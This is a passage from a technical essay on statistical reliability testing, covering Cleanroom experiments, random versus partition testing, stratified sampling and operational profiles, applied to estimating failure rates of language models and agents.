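The experiment by Selby and his colleagues had a comparison group. In 1982, ten student teams at the University of Maryland used Cleanroom to write an email system of about 1,500 lines in six weeks. Five teams on the following year's course wrote the same system but could run and debug their programs. Nearly all the teams had three members. To build a usage profile, the researchers asked eleven experienced users of a university mail system how often they used each function. Selby then ran 50 random user sessions on each team's final version.

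| Measure | Cleanroom average | Comparison average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the required functions | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 |
| Successful sessions, leaving out repeats of a failure already seen | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 |
| Successful sessions, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 |
| Releases delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large in Cleanroom's favour if the method made no difference. The clearest result is that all ten Cleanroom teams delivered every planned release on schedule, compared with two of the five other teams. The quality results also favour Cleanroom but are much less certain. Excluding one comparison team that consisted of a single experienced programmer weakens them further, raising the first three p-values to 0.197, 0.128 and 0.285.

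Selby and his colleagues give more prominence to the success rate that excludes repeated failures. An estimate of reliability in use should count every failure, because a user who runs into the same fault twice has experienced two failures. When every failure is counted, about 21% of sessions failed for the Cleanroom teams and 41% for the others. The difference is large, but with so few teams it could easily be due to chance.

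We can't judge the value of usage sampling from this experiment, because both groups had it. Selby tested every release from every team with random sessions drawn from the same profile and told the teams which sessions had failed. The main difference was that the Cleanroom teams could not run their own programs and had to rely on reading and inspection. The result is therefore mild evidence that careful reading works better than debugging for students writing a small program.

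### The case against dropping unit and coverage tests

A few of the Cleanroom students felt their programs had not had a "full test". Random sessions may never reach the part of a program that handles an unusual input. Coverage testing aims to run every part of the code at least once, including both outcomes of each branch. In unit testing, developers run each small piece separately before they assemble the whole, so a fault is usually easy to trace. Selby and his colleagues suggest adding tests that enforce more coverage.

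Mills replies that unit testing does harm. Citing Adams, he says that at least 15% of fixes introduce a new fault, often a deeper one. He attributes this to programmers' tendency to change the code until a wrong output is right, without checking the function as a whole. He compares programmers who debug to typists who look at the keys, a habit that seemed natural until people learned touch typing. But the 15% figure supports his case less than he suggests. If each bad fix adds one fault, 100 fixes still remove a net 85. The certification team's findings also lead to fixes, and Mills's only reason to expect those to go better is that the faults tend to be simpler.

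Mills's argument against coverage testing uses Adams's data on how often faults cause failures. He assumes that coverage testing is equally likely to find any fault, however rarely it affects users. If $\lambda$ is the failure rate of a single fault, fixing the next fault that coverage testing finds lowers the software's failure rate by the mean, $\overline{\lambda}$, on average. Usage testing finds faults in proportion to how often they cause failures, so fixing the next one lowers the failure rate by $\overline{\lambda^2}/\overline{\lambda}$ on average. For Adams's faults, the second reduction is about 30 times the first.

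The factor of 30 applies only to the next fix, and most of it comes from the two most frequent classes of fault, which contain only 1.6% of the faults. Once the developers have fixed those, the same calculation gives a factor of about 8. The comparison also counts fixes and ignores the time it takes to find each fault, which is long when a fault rarely causes a failure in use. Mills has a good argument for testing by use before anything else, but it doesn't follow that developers should never run a unit test or check which branches the random tests have missed.

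### A chain without memory

In a Markov chain, the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. As Poore and Trammell put it, the states "have no memory". This works for the menu because a tester can predict what a key will do from the cursor position and the existence of a project alone. Where earlier events matter, the modeller has to split a state to distinguish them. For example, "follow-up" might become "follow-up after a good answer" and "follow-up after a bad answer".

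Under this assumption, a user in the information service's chain who has just asked a tenth follow-up is exactly as likely to ask another as one who has just asked the first, however good or bad the answers were. In a real conversation, a user may rephrase a question because the last answer missed the point, or ask for a change to the second paragraph of a letter that the model drafted five messages ago. If testers split states to capture this history, the chain soon becomes too large to manage. If messages came in only ten types and the next one depended on the previous five, the chain would need 100,000 states and a million transition probabilities. It would still record only the type of each message and not the wording, which can change a language model's answer.

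A modeller could treat the whole conversation so far as the current state. The next message would then, by definition, depend only on the current state, but almost every state would occur just once in the records, so there would be no frequencies for estimating the probabilities. Conversations are also harder to model because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, and a new version of the model may answer differently. With the menu, the specification fixes the response to each key, so testers can write down the next state in advance.

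## Sampling by use compared with searching for faults

Mills's argument against coverage testing was part of a wider dispute about which kind of testing leaves software more reliable. Most of the industry disagreed with him. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) reports that only a small minority of organisations tested by simulating normal use. It also reports that experienced developers of flight-control software found the suggestion of giving up the deliberate search for faults profoundly disturbing. Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, said Cleanroom led to "false confidence". Case studies could not settle the question because projects differ in too many ways, so researchers compared the strategies using mathematical models.

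### The chance of finding a failure

The early models compared random testing with *partition testing*, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes and run at least one test from each. A class might contain all the inputs that use a certain feature or follow the same path through the code. In random testing, testers draw the same total number of inputs from the whole set.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class of inputs *homogeneous* if its inputs either all fail or all succeed. Partition testing works perfectly if the classes are homogeneous. For example, say one input in 100 fails and testers divide the inputs into 100 classes of equal size. If the failing inputs fill exactly one class, one test per class is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests find one 63% of the time. If the failing inputs fill half of each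 of two classes, the chance for partition testing drops to 75%. If they are spread evenly over all the classes, it is 63%, the same as for random testing.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos simulated random testing and partition testing, counting path testing as a kind of partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor recount that the two strategies came out almost equal, even though the assumptions seemed to favour partition testing. Random tests also take less work to prepare, because they don't require analysing the program first. In the example where partition testing has a 75% chance, 200 random tests would have an 87% chance. This advantage disappears if checking the outputs takes most of the work, since every extra test adds an output to check.

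Hamlet and Taylor extended the analysis to find out when partition testing does well, and concluded that it helps most when the classes are narrow and based on failures that the testers have reason to expect. For example, a programmer may suspect that a program mishandles collisions in a hash table, where two items are assigned to the same slot. If the suspicion is right, most inputs that cause a collision will fail, and a few tests of that class will reveal the fault. But testers can't design a partition that is sure to expose every fault unless they already know where the faults are.

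*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, argues that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Ntafos (2001) notes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* that later studies concentrated on a version of partition testing in which larger classes get proportionally more tests.

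The way tests are allocated among classes can greatly affect the chance of finding a failure. Suppose that one class contains 90% of the inputs and another contains 10%. One input in ten fails in the large class, and none fail in the small one. Ten random tests find at least one failure 61% of the time. Five tests from each class do so only 41% of the time, because half of the tests are drawn from the class with no failures. Nine tests from the large class and one from the small class have a very slightly higher chance of finding a failure than ten random tests.

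This holds in general. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in class $i$, $f_i$ the failure rate there and $f$ the overall failure rate. If the $n$ tests follow the shares exactly, partition testing misses every failure with probability

$$\prod_i (1-f_i)^{p_i n} = \Big[\prod_i (1-f_i)^{p_i}\Big]^n \le (1-f)^n$$

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean, which can't exceed the arithmetic mean, $1-f$. Random testing misses every failure with probability $(1-f)^n$, so proportional partition testing is never more likely to miss them all, wherever the failures are.

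### Delivered reliability

These comparisons count a strategy as better if it is more likely to find at least one failure, however rarely that failure would affect users. Frankl and colleagues instead compare strategies by *delivered reliability*, the program's reliability after testing. They assume that developers fix whatever the tests reveal, and measure reliability by the probability that the corrected program fails in use.

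Because engineers can't agree on what counts as one fault, the model uses *failure regions*. A failure region is a set of inputs that fail until the developers make a particular change to the program, after which they all succeed. Let $s_j$ be the probability that a demand in use falls into region $j$, and $d_j$ the probability that a single test does. If the regions do not overlap and the tests are independent, the expected probability of failure on demand after $n$ tests and the resulting fixes is

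$$\sum_j s_j (1-d_j)^n$$

Under sampling by use, $d_j$ equals $s_j$. Fault-seeking testers hope to make $d_j$ much larger, at least for the regions that matter.

Suppose a program has two failure regions. Users hit the common one once in 1,000 demands and the rare one once in a million. The table compares three ways of choosing 1,000 tests.

| Choice of tests | Chance per test of hitting the common region | Chance per test of hitting the rare region | Chance of finding any failure | Expected failure probability after fixes |
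|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by use | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 63% | 0.00037 |
| Fault-seeking, poor guess | 0.0001 | 0.1 | Almost 100% | 0.00090 |
| Fault-seeking, good guess | 0.01 | 0.1 | Almost 100% | Below 0.0000001 |

The testers with the poor guess are almost certain to find a failure, but they usually find only the rare one, so the program they deliver fails about two and a half times as often as the one tested by use. Testers with a good guess do far better than either. Frankl and colleagues also show special cases in which each kind of testing is better. Which kind is better depends on whether the testers' suspicions are right and, for sampling by use, on whether the profile is accurate.

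The averages in the table don't show how widely the results vary. Sampling by use leaves the common region in place 37% of the time, and the program then still fails about once in 1,000 demands. Otherwise, it fails at most about once in a million, so no single program has a failure rate near the average of 0.00037. Frankl and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably prefer a nearly certain modest improvement to a small chance of a big one, even if the average is worse.

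Their model is deliberately simple. Each test is one input to a program that gives one result, stops and keeps no state. They assume that every fix removes a failure region without creating another, although evidence from Hatton and Mills suggests that real fixes often introduce new faults. The model also measures a failure's importance only by its frequency, so each grade of severity would again need its own calculation.

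### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Even if fault-seeking tests produce the more reliable program, they do not measure its reliability. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between testing to find failures and testing to gain confidence. Zhao compares the two aims to driving practice and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner assesses how the learner drives in conditions like those of ordinary driving.

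After developers fix the faults that a fault-seeking test suite exposed, the program will pass the suite. Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to give that pass any further significance, since the developers changed the program to achieve it.

They nevertheless consider partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that sampling by use would reveal them too late. Testers can work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, then test those. Similarly, OpenAI considers traditional evaluations of language models better for rare but severe risks, and replayed user traffic better for the range of problems likely to occur after release.

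A percentage from hard prompts can be converted to a rate in use only if the testers know how they sampled the prompts. Suppose that they choose input $x$ with probability $Q(x)$, while users supply it with probability $P(x)$. The probability of failure on demand is then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that the system fails on $x$. Each test therefore needs a weight of $P(x)/Q(x)$. If testers select an input ten times as often as users do, a failure on it counts for a tenth. People who invent difficult prompts at their desks have no idea what $Q(x)$ is. The formula also requires $Q(x)$ to be above zero wherever users can encounter a failure.

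To estimate how much a topic contributes to the failure rate, testers need a random sample of the questions users actually ask about it, as well as the topic's share of all questions. Suppose that testers write 200 difficult questions about drug doses, the model fails on 40 of them, and 2% of users' questions are about doses. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.20 gives 0.4%, which is probably too high because users' ordinary questions about doses are likely to be easier than the 200 test questions.

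Hard prompts don't even reliably show whether a problem is getting better or worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in the OpenAI trials of deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, standard tests correctly predicted the direction of a substantial change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replayed traffic.

### Reweighting an uneven sample

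Testers can still concentrate on risky inputs and estimate a rate, provided that they sample randomly within each class. They divide use into usage classes, test some classes more heavily than their shares would justify, and combine the results according to the true shares:

$$\hat f = \sum_i p_i \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of use in class $i$, $n_i$ is the number of tests in that class and $k_i$ is the number that failed. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to another, is

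$$\text{Var}(\hat f) = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2 f_i(1-f_i)}{n_i}$$

For a plain random sample of $n$ tests, the variance is $f(1-f)/n$. If the testers allocate tests in proportion to use, stratifying lowers the variance by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(f_i-f)^2$. The reduction is zero if every class fails equally often, and it grows as the failure rates differ more. Proportional allocation with correct shares therefore can't make the estimate less precise than plain random sampling.

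An uneven allocation can save much more, but it can also make the estimate worse. The variance is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i\sqrt{f_i(1-f_i)}$, so the best number of tests for a class increases with both its share of use and how hard its outcomes are to predict.

In the earlier Fone Follower example, adding a subscriber accounts for 0.0005 of use and fails one time in ten, while everything else fails once in 100,000. The overall rate is 60 failures per million. With 10,000 random tests, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 77 per million, which is larger than the rate. The best allocation of those 10,000 tests gives about 450 to adding a subscriber, compared with the five expected under random sampling, and lowers the standard error to 33 per million. A plain random sample would need about 55,000 tests to match that precision.

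But if the testers used 9,900 of the 10,000 tests on adding a subscriber, the standard error would rise to 316 per million, four times that of the plain random sample. They would measure the failure rate of one small operation very precisely but have only 100 tests left for everything else.

The best allocation depends on the failure rates the testers are trying to measure, so they have to guess those rates or run a small pilot first. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but, unlike an error in the shares $p_i$, does not bias it.

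### Labelling fewer examples for neural networks

Reweighting is most useful when the system is easy to run but its outputs are hard to judge. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to know how accurately a neural network trained abroad will classify its patients' scans. The hospital has plenty of scans, but finding out whether a growth is malignant may require a biopsy.

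Li and colleagues also argue that fault-seeking testing suits neural networks less well than ordinary programs. Developers expect a network to get some inputs wrong, and they can rarely tell from a single mistake what to repair. In terms of Frankl's model, a network has no clearly bounded failure region that a single correction would remove. The failure rate in actual use therefore matters more than any particular failure.

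Their first method groups the inputs by the network's confidence in its answers and samples from each group. It works very well when the network suits the new data, but its performance drops drastically when the network doesn't, because the confidence scores are then unreliable too. This weakness matters for the hospital, which is testing the network because it may not suit local patients.

The second method uses the network's last hidden layer, the set of internal values from which the network calculates its answer. It selects a small set of inputs whose values in this layer have nearly the same distribution as those of the whole unlabelled collection. Li and colleagues expected these values to remain informative when the final answers become unreliable. In experiments with several image-recognition networks, the method needed about half as many labelled inputs as simple random sampling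 to reach the same precision.

### Choosing which conversations to grade

Companies have since combined uneven sampling with grading by language models. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) applies the method to content that people view on an online platform. A machine-learning model guides the sampling, a language model labels the selected items, and a statistical estimator converts the labels into daily rates with confidence intervals. A single sample can give separate rates for, say, different countries or newer and older content. The platform keeps the absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders mostly see relative results.

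OpenAI has developed LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") to search conversations with its models for high-value safety evaluation data. It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, simple statistical models that estimate the probability that an item belongs to a category. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, and similar texts usually get similar numbers. As the name suggests, the search proceeds in rounds, which should make it good at finding more examples of a known problem. To estimate a failure rate from such a search, OpenAI would also need to know each conversation's probability of selection and to grade some conversations that the classifier labels harmless.

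A weak signal can help reviewers find failures while barely improving their estimate of the overall failure rate. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that conversations in which the user's mood gets worse are roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. Suppose these conversations make up 10% of traffic, and misbehaviour occurs in 0.2% of them and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers who read only these conversations will find nearly twice as many problems per hour as they would in a random sample. But if they want to estimate the overall rate, even the best split of the sample between the two groups reduces the number of conversations they have to grade by only about 1.4%.

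Testers can also reweight the random replies that a model gives to one prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues create unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference. Suppose that a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and its unsafe version does so once in ten. Each occurrence from the unsafe version then counts as 0.001 of a failure. The unsafe version would be expected to give the reply 50 times in 500 attempts, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. Angell and colleagues match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

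In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a mixture of the model and a less safe variant, and report a 30-fold reduction in rollouts on Qwen 3 4B, a small language model. Both methods reduce the computation needed to estimate $f(x)$, the failure probability for a given input. They do not supply $P(x)$, so testers still need to know what users ask.

### A classifier that flags 1% of traffic

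Suppose a developer's classifier flags 1% of the model's replies as likely failures. The developer grades 5,000 random flagged replies and 5,000 random unflagged ones, and finds 50 failures in the first group and none in the second.

| Class | Share of traffic | Turns graded | Failures | Failures per 100,000 turns of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Unflagged | 0.99 | 5,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly as many as 59 |

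The raw failure rate is 50 in 10,000 turns, or 0.5%. Reweighting gives 0.01 × 50/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000 = 0.0001, or 10 failures per 100,000 turns, one-fiftieth of the raw rate. The flagged class's contribution to this estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 13 failures per 100,000 turns.

The failure rate of the unflagged class is much less certain. If it were 0.0006, the developer would have a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 turns. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.0006, and multiplying it by 0.99 gives 59 failures per 100,000 turns of all traffic. OpenAI uses the same arithmetic for WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With 100,000 samples, a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

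The developer's results are compatible with the classifier catching nearly every failure or missing six out of seven. Grading another 5,000 flagged turns would narrow the interval around 10 but would not change the limit of 59.

A plain random sample would have given the developer a lower upper limit on the total failure rate. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain one failure on average. If it contained exactly one, the upper limit for all traffic would be about 47 per 100,000, compared with roughly 70 from the uneven sample. Grading 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged turns would be a sensible compromise. It would probably still find about ten failures to study, and if no unflagged turn failed, the upper limit for unflagged turns would fall to 33 per 100,000.

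The weights also make the estimate sensitive to mistakes in the unflagged class. One failure there would raise the estimate from 10 to 30 per 100,000, while one more in the flagged class would add only 0.2. A grader that wrongly rejects one good reply in 1,000 would produce about five false alarms among the unflagged turns, raising the estimate to about 110. It is therefore worth having people check every apparent failure there.

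To lower the limit for the unflagged class to 10 per 100,000, the developer would have to grade about 30,000 unflagged turns without finding a failure. Oversampling the flagged turns saves work only if the classifier catches most of the failures, and the developer has to grade a great many unflagged turns to establish that.

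## What counts as one use of a language model

The developer with the classifier counted failures per turn. It could have counted them per conversation, per completed task or per hour of operation, and each unit would have given a different figure for the same behaviour. The unit chosen as one demand also determines what the operational profile has to describe.

### Replies, conversations, tasks and hours

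Suppose a model holds 1,000 conversations of five replies each, and 50 of the 5,000 replies contain a serious error, each in a different conversation. In 30 of those 50 conversations, the user notices the error and gets a correct answer before leaving. All 1,000 conversations together take 100 hours.

| Demand | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The reply contains a serious error | 1% |
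| One conversation | At least one reply contains a serious error | 5% |
| One task | The user leaves without a correct answer | 2% |
| One hour | A serious error occurs | 0.5 errors per hour |

If the same 50 errors had all occurred in ten conversations, the error rate per reply would still be 1%, but the share of conversations with an error would fall from 5% to 1%. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the errors cluster and how often users recover from them.

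It is sensible to count a single reply as one use of a model that sorts emails into folders. When the work takes several turns, Zhao suggests counting a whole task, such as resolving a billing dispute, as one use. But checking only the final result can hide failures, such as when the model reveals another customer's address in its second reply and then gives a correct answer in its fifth.

Rates per hour suit agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools. But an agent that becomes twice as fast, with the same number of errors per task, will make twice as many errors per hour. Rates per action can also be deceptively small. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the result, the task fails 18% of the time.

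The testers also have to decide when a task ends. A customer who stops replying may have found the answer or given up. If 10% of conversations end this way and another 2% fail clearly, the failure rate is 2% or 12%, depending on whether the testers count the first group as successes or failures. Zhao wants them to settle this in advance, and also to decide how to treat requests that the model passes to a human and conversations that reach a turn limit.

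### Dependence between turns

Replies in one conversation are not independent, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. A misunderstanding in the first reply can spoil the rest. If all conversations have $m$ replies and the outcomes of any two replies in a conversation have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ replies contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

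independent ones. With 2,000 replies in conversations of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about 667. Treating the conversation as the demand removes this problem but leaves others, since separate conversations may involve the same customer, the same faulty document or the same server outage. Zhao therefore recommends recording these links when collecting the data.

Repeated attempts at one problem can also add little to the success rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 short programming problems. The model solved 47.1% of them at the first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. If it had had the same 47.1% chance on every problem at each attempt, it would have solved 85% within three. The model evidently solves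 some problems almost every time and others hardly ever, so trying again after a failure seldom helps.

### Conditions besides the user's words

The request "Tidy up this folder" is harmless if the model can only read files but risky if it can delete them. The profile therefore has to include the conditions under which the model receives a request, as well as the request's wording.

| Condition | How it can change the outcome |
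|---|---|
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | An instruction to be brief may cut out a necessary warning |
| Conversation history | "Make it shorter" means nothing without the earlier draft |
| Tools | A calculator prevents some errors in arithmetic, while a web search can bring in false information |
| Files and retrieved documents | The right answer may be missing, out of date or hard to read |
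| Language | The model may know a subject less well in Swahili than in English |
| Permissions | The same mistaken command may do nothing or delete a database |

Zhao includes histories and languages in the profile but treats the system prompt and permissions as part of the service's configuration, which the testers hold fixed. This division works for a company that runs one support assistant. A developer that sells access to its model to thousands of companies can't hold the system prompt fixed, because each customer writes its own. For that developer, system prompts belong in the profile, with a frequency for each kind.

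If each of the six conditions had only five possible values, there would be 15,625 combinations, and most would be rare or absent in a log of 10,000 demands. Multiplying the shares of the individual values, as in the telephone billing profile, would not reliably estimate how often each combination occurs, because the conditions are not independent. It is safer to sample whole demands with their conditions attached.

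### Why topics may be the wrong classes

A developer can easily sort conversations into topics such as health, law and programming. Whether these make good usage classes depends on how failures occur within them. The failure rate of class $i$ is an average over its inputs:

$$f_i = \sum_{x \in i} P(x \mid i)\,f(x)$$

Here $P(x \mid i)$ is the share of the class's use that comes from input $x$. Testers can estimate $f_i$ correctly if they sample inputs in proportion to use, or if all inputs in the class fail about equally often, in which case any selection works.

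Suppose that a model fails on 1% of health questions about common symptoms and on 20% of those that ask it to interpret an uploaded laboratory report. If 90% of health questions are about symptoms and 10% are about uploaded reports, the overall failure rate for health questions is 2.9%. If the share about uploaded reports later grows to 30%, the rate rises to 6.7%, even though health questions may still make up the same share of all use. A separate class for questions with uploaded documents would have revealed the shift.

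Differences in wording can matter even when the task is the same. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to the format of a prompt, with no change in meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That is the largest gap they found in an old and fairly small model, and it doesn't show how often real users choose the bad formats. To include such variation, Zhao divides the profile into two levels:

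$$\text{PFD} = \sum_d P(d) \sum_x K(x \mid d)\,f(x)$$

$P(d)$ is the probability of a demand such as "explain this charge on my bill", and $K(x \mid d)$ is the probability that a user expresses that demand as input $x$. Testers can easily invent paraphrases, but to estimate $K$ they also need to know how often people use each one. If they draw real messages at random, the sample already includes this variation in wording, and a separate allowance for it would count it twice.

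### Dividing the input space into cells

If failure rates vary within classes, one remedy is to make the classes very small. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried this with classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Their main example has points on a square, each with one of two labels. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004, small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label.

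For each cell, they then estimated the probability that the next input would fall there by smoothing the density of the recorded points. They estimated the classifier's failure rate in the cell by running it on random points drawn from there. They multiplied the two numbers and added up the results for all 62,500 cells, which is the same weighted sum as for the operations of a telephone service.

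The plain average of the local failure rates was 0.30%, but weighting by use raised it to 0.49%. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where the inputs were also densest. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, weighting had the opposite effect and lowered the figure from 10.7% to 3.7%. (The published 97.5% upper limit for the points is also 0.49%, which looks too low. The variance and formula in the paper give about 0.9%.)

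The method makes some strong assumptions. Zhao and colleagues treat inputs as uniformly distributed within a cell, which is plausible only if the cell is tiny. They also assume that the dataset follows the operational profile, although developers often collect equal numbers of each label for training. For cells with no labelled points, they take the classifier's majority answer as correct, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell appears perfect there.

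The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input. Adding a third coordinate to the points would raise the number of cells from 62,500 to more than 15 million, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. For the digits, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image into eight numbers and assessed only the 170,000 most frequent cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops the method further for underwater and ground vehicles. It starts from a safety target for the whole vehicle and works out what that target requires of the classifier.

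There is no convenient measure of distance between texts for defining the cells. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, and two questions with no words in common can mean the same thing. Zhao cautions that even two prompts with similar embeddings may not require the same thing of the model.

### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Zhao and colleagues use much larger classes in their method, HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models). They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a specified number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. A task may consist of several related prompts. For $n$ independent tasks, reliability is $(1-\text{PFD})^n$, the same calculation as for the clerk's 1,000 dates.

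The method groups tasks into *domains* and divides those into *subdomains*. The experiments cover two domains, coding and reasoning, each with two subdomains, and use one benchmark for each subdomain. The overall success rate is a weighted average of the subdomains' success rates, where a subdomain's weight is its share of its domain's use multiplied by the domain's share of all use.

Subdomains in the same domain also share information. If one has ten test results and another has 1,000, the estimate for the first moves towards the second's result. This helps when the two depend on similar skills, but can mislead when a model is good at one and bad at the other. Results in one domain do not affect estimates for another, on the grounds that success in coding reveals little about legal work.

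The "imprecise" part concerns beliefs held before testing. A Bayesian analysis combines these prior beliefs with the test results, but assessors can rarely defend one exact prior. Suppose that a model passes seven of ten tests and the assessor's prior is worth one to three imaginary passes and one to three imaginary failures. The estimated success rate then ranges from 8/14 to 10/14, or 57% to 71%. With 700 passes in 1,000 tests, the same priors give 69.8% to 70.0%. HIP-LLM applies a range of priors to a whole hierarchy and reports the range of results.

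The proportions in the profile come from how many questions each benchmark's creators collected. Reading questions make up 85% of the assumed use because the two reading benchmarks are large, and data-science problems make up 80% of the coding because that benchmark has about four times as many problems as the other coding benchmark. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer these proportions only as stand-ins to demonstrate the method.

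A change in these shares can greatly change the result. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Ignoring the uncertainty in these scores, two invented mixes of the tests give the following results:

| Share of BoolQ and RACE-H | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, all of the next ten tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next task |
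|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 83.8% | 17% | 88.8% |
| 20% and 80% | 62.3% | 0.9% | 85.2% |

The mix matters much more for GPT-4o because its two scores are so far apart. GPT-4o would overtake Sonnet only if BoolQ made up more than about 97% of the questions. The example is more useful for illustrating the calculation than for measuring GPT-4o, because the paper's results are inconsistent. The published scores and benchmark shares imply an overall success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o, but the paper elsewhere gives 80% to 87% for all four models tested.

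HIP-LLM also requires a fresh session for each task, so it doesn't apply to agents with memory. It tries to estimate how much this matters by asking 300 BoolQ questions in one session, until the history reaches about 200 kilobytes. It then assumes a simple relationship between the length of the history and the dependence of the answers, and recalculates the results with a BoolQ success rate of up to 94.5% instead of 91.5%. The overall estimates change smoothly, which is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the calculations don't cover the possibility that a real history could lower the success rate or cause a run of failures.

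### Carrying an uncertain profile into the claim

Even when a developer has a usage log, the shares of the classes are uncertain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to systems of several models and give a range for each share. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged demands belong to class $k$, the range is

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

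The number $s$ is the weight of the prior belief, measured in imaginary demands. The lower end of the range is the class's share if none of these demands belong to it, and the upper end is its share if all of them do. If 10 of 100 logged demands belong to a class and $s$ is 2, its share lies between 10/102 and 12/102, or 9.8% and 11.8%. A class that never appears in the log gets a range of 0% to 2.0%, since it may still occur in use.

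This range covers only the choice of prior belief. It leaves out chance variation in which 100 demands entered the log, which matters more here. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 10 in 100 runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If the class fails 20% of the time and everything else fails 1% of the time, the formula's range gives an overall failure rate of 2.9% to 3.2%, while the confidence interval gives 2.0% to 4.3%. A claim based on the formula's range would look considerably more precise than the log justifies.

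With more than two classes, the shares must also add up to 1, so they can't all be at their upper limits at once. The developer can find the worst case by giving the largest permitted shares to the classes that fail most often.

### Nine substances and 270 calls

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard statements. Three models read the same page separately, and the system keeps each statement that at least two report. Each demand is one substance, and the output counts as correct only if the whole list matches the agency's.

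The researchers gave nine substances to each model ten times, for 270 calls in total, and excluded three calls because of server errors. For substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed on none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 of 69, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 30 of 70. The majority vote failed on 1 of 70, so voting failed much less often than the weakest model but was no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

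The failures depended heavily on the substance. All seven of Gemini's failures came from a single substance, and Qwen failed on the same three substances every time. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. The lower end seems more accurate for Qwen, since nine of its ten runs on each substance added almost no information.

The choice of unit makes a large difference here too. The voting system failed on 1.4% of runs. If a substance counts as failed when any of its ten runs failed, the system failed on one of the seven substances (14%), but if most of the runs must fail, it failed on none. At the level of substances, the ranges for the voting system and GPT-5-mini overlap too widely to tell the two apart.

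The vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. One of the two remaining models left out a hazard statement, so the system dropped that statement. Model availability was part of the operating conditions, and a profile made up only of chemicals would not have included it.

The researchers declared a profile instead of estimating one from a log, so the study did not test the formula for uncertain shares. They assigned 20% of use to substances with one hazard statement and 80% to those with more. Letting the first share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the voting system's failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. A developer also could not sort new requests into these classes without first solving the task, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that classes for use with a log need to depend on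 something visible in the input.

### Zhao's research programme

Zhao lists ten things a reliability claim has to settle. The questions in the table apply them to his example, an assistant that answers billing questions but can't change accounts.
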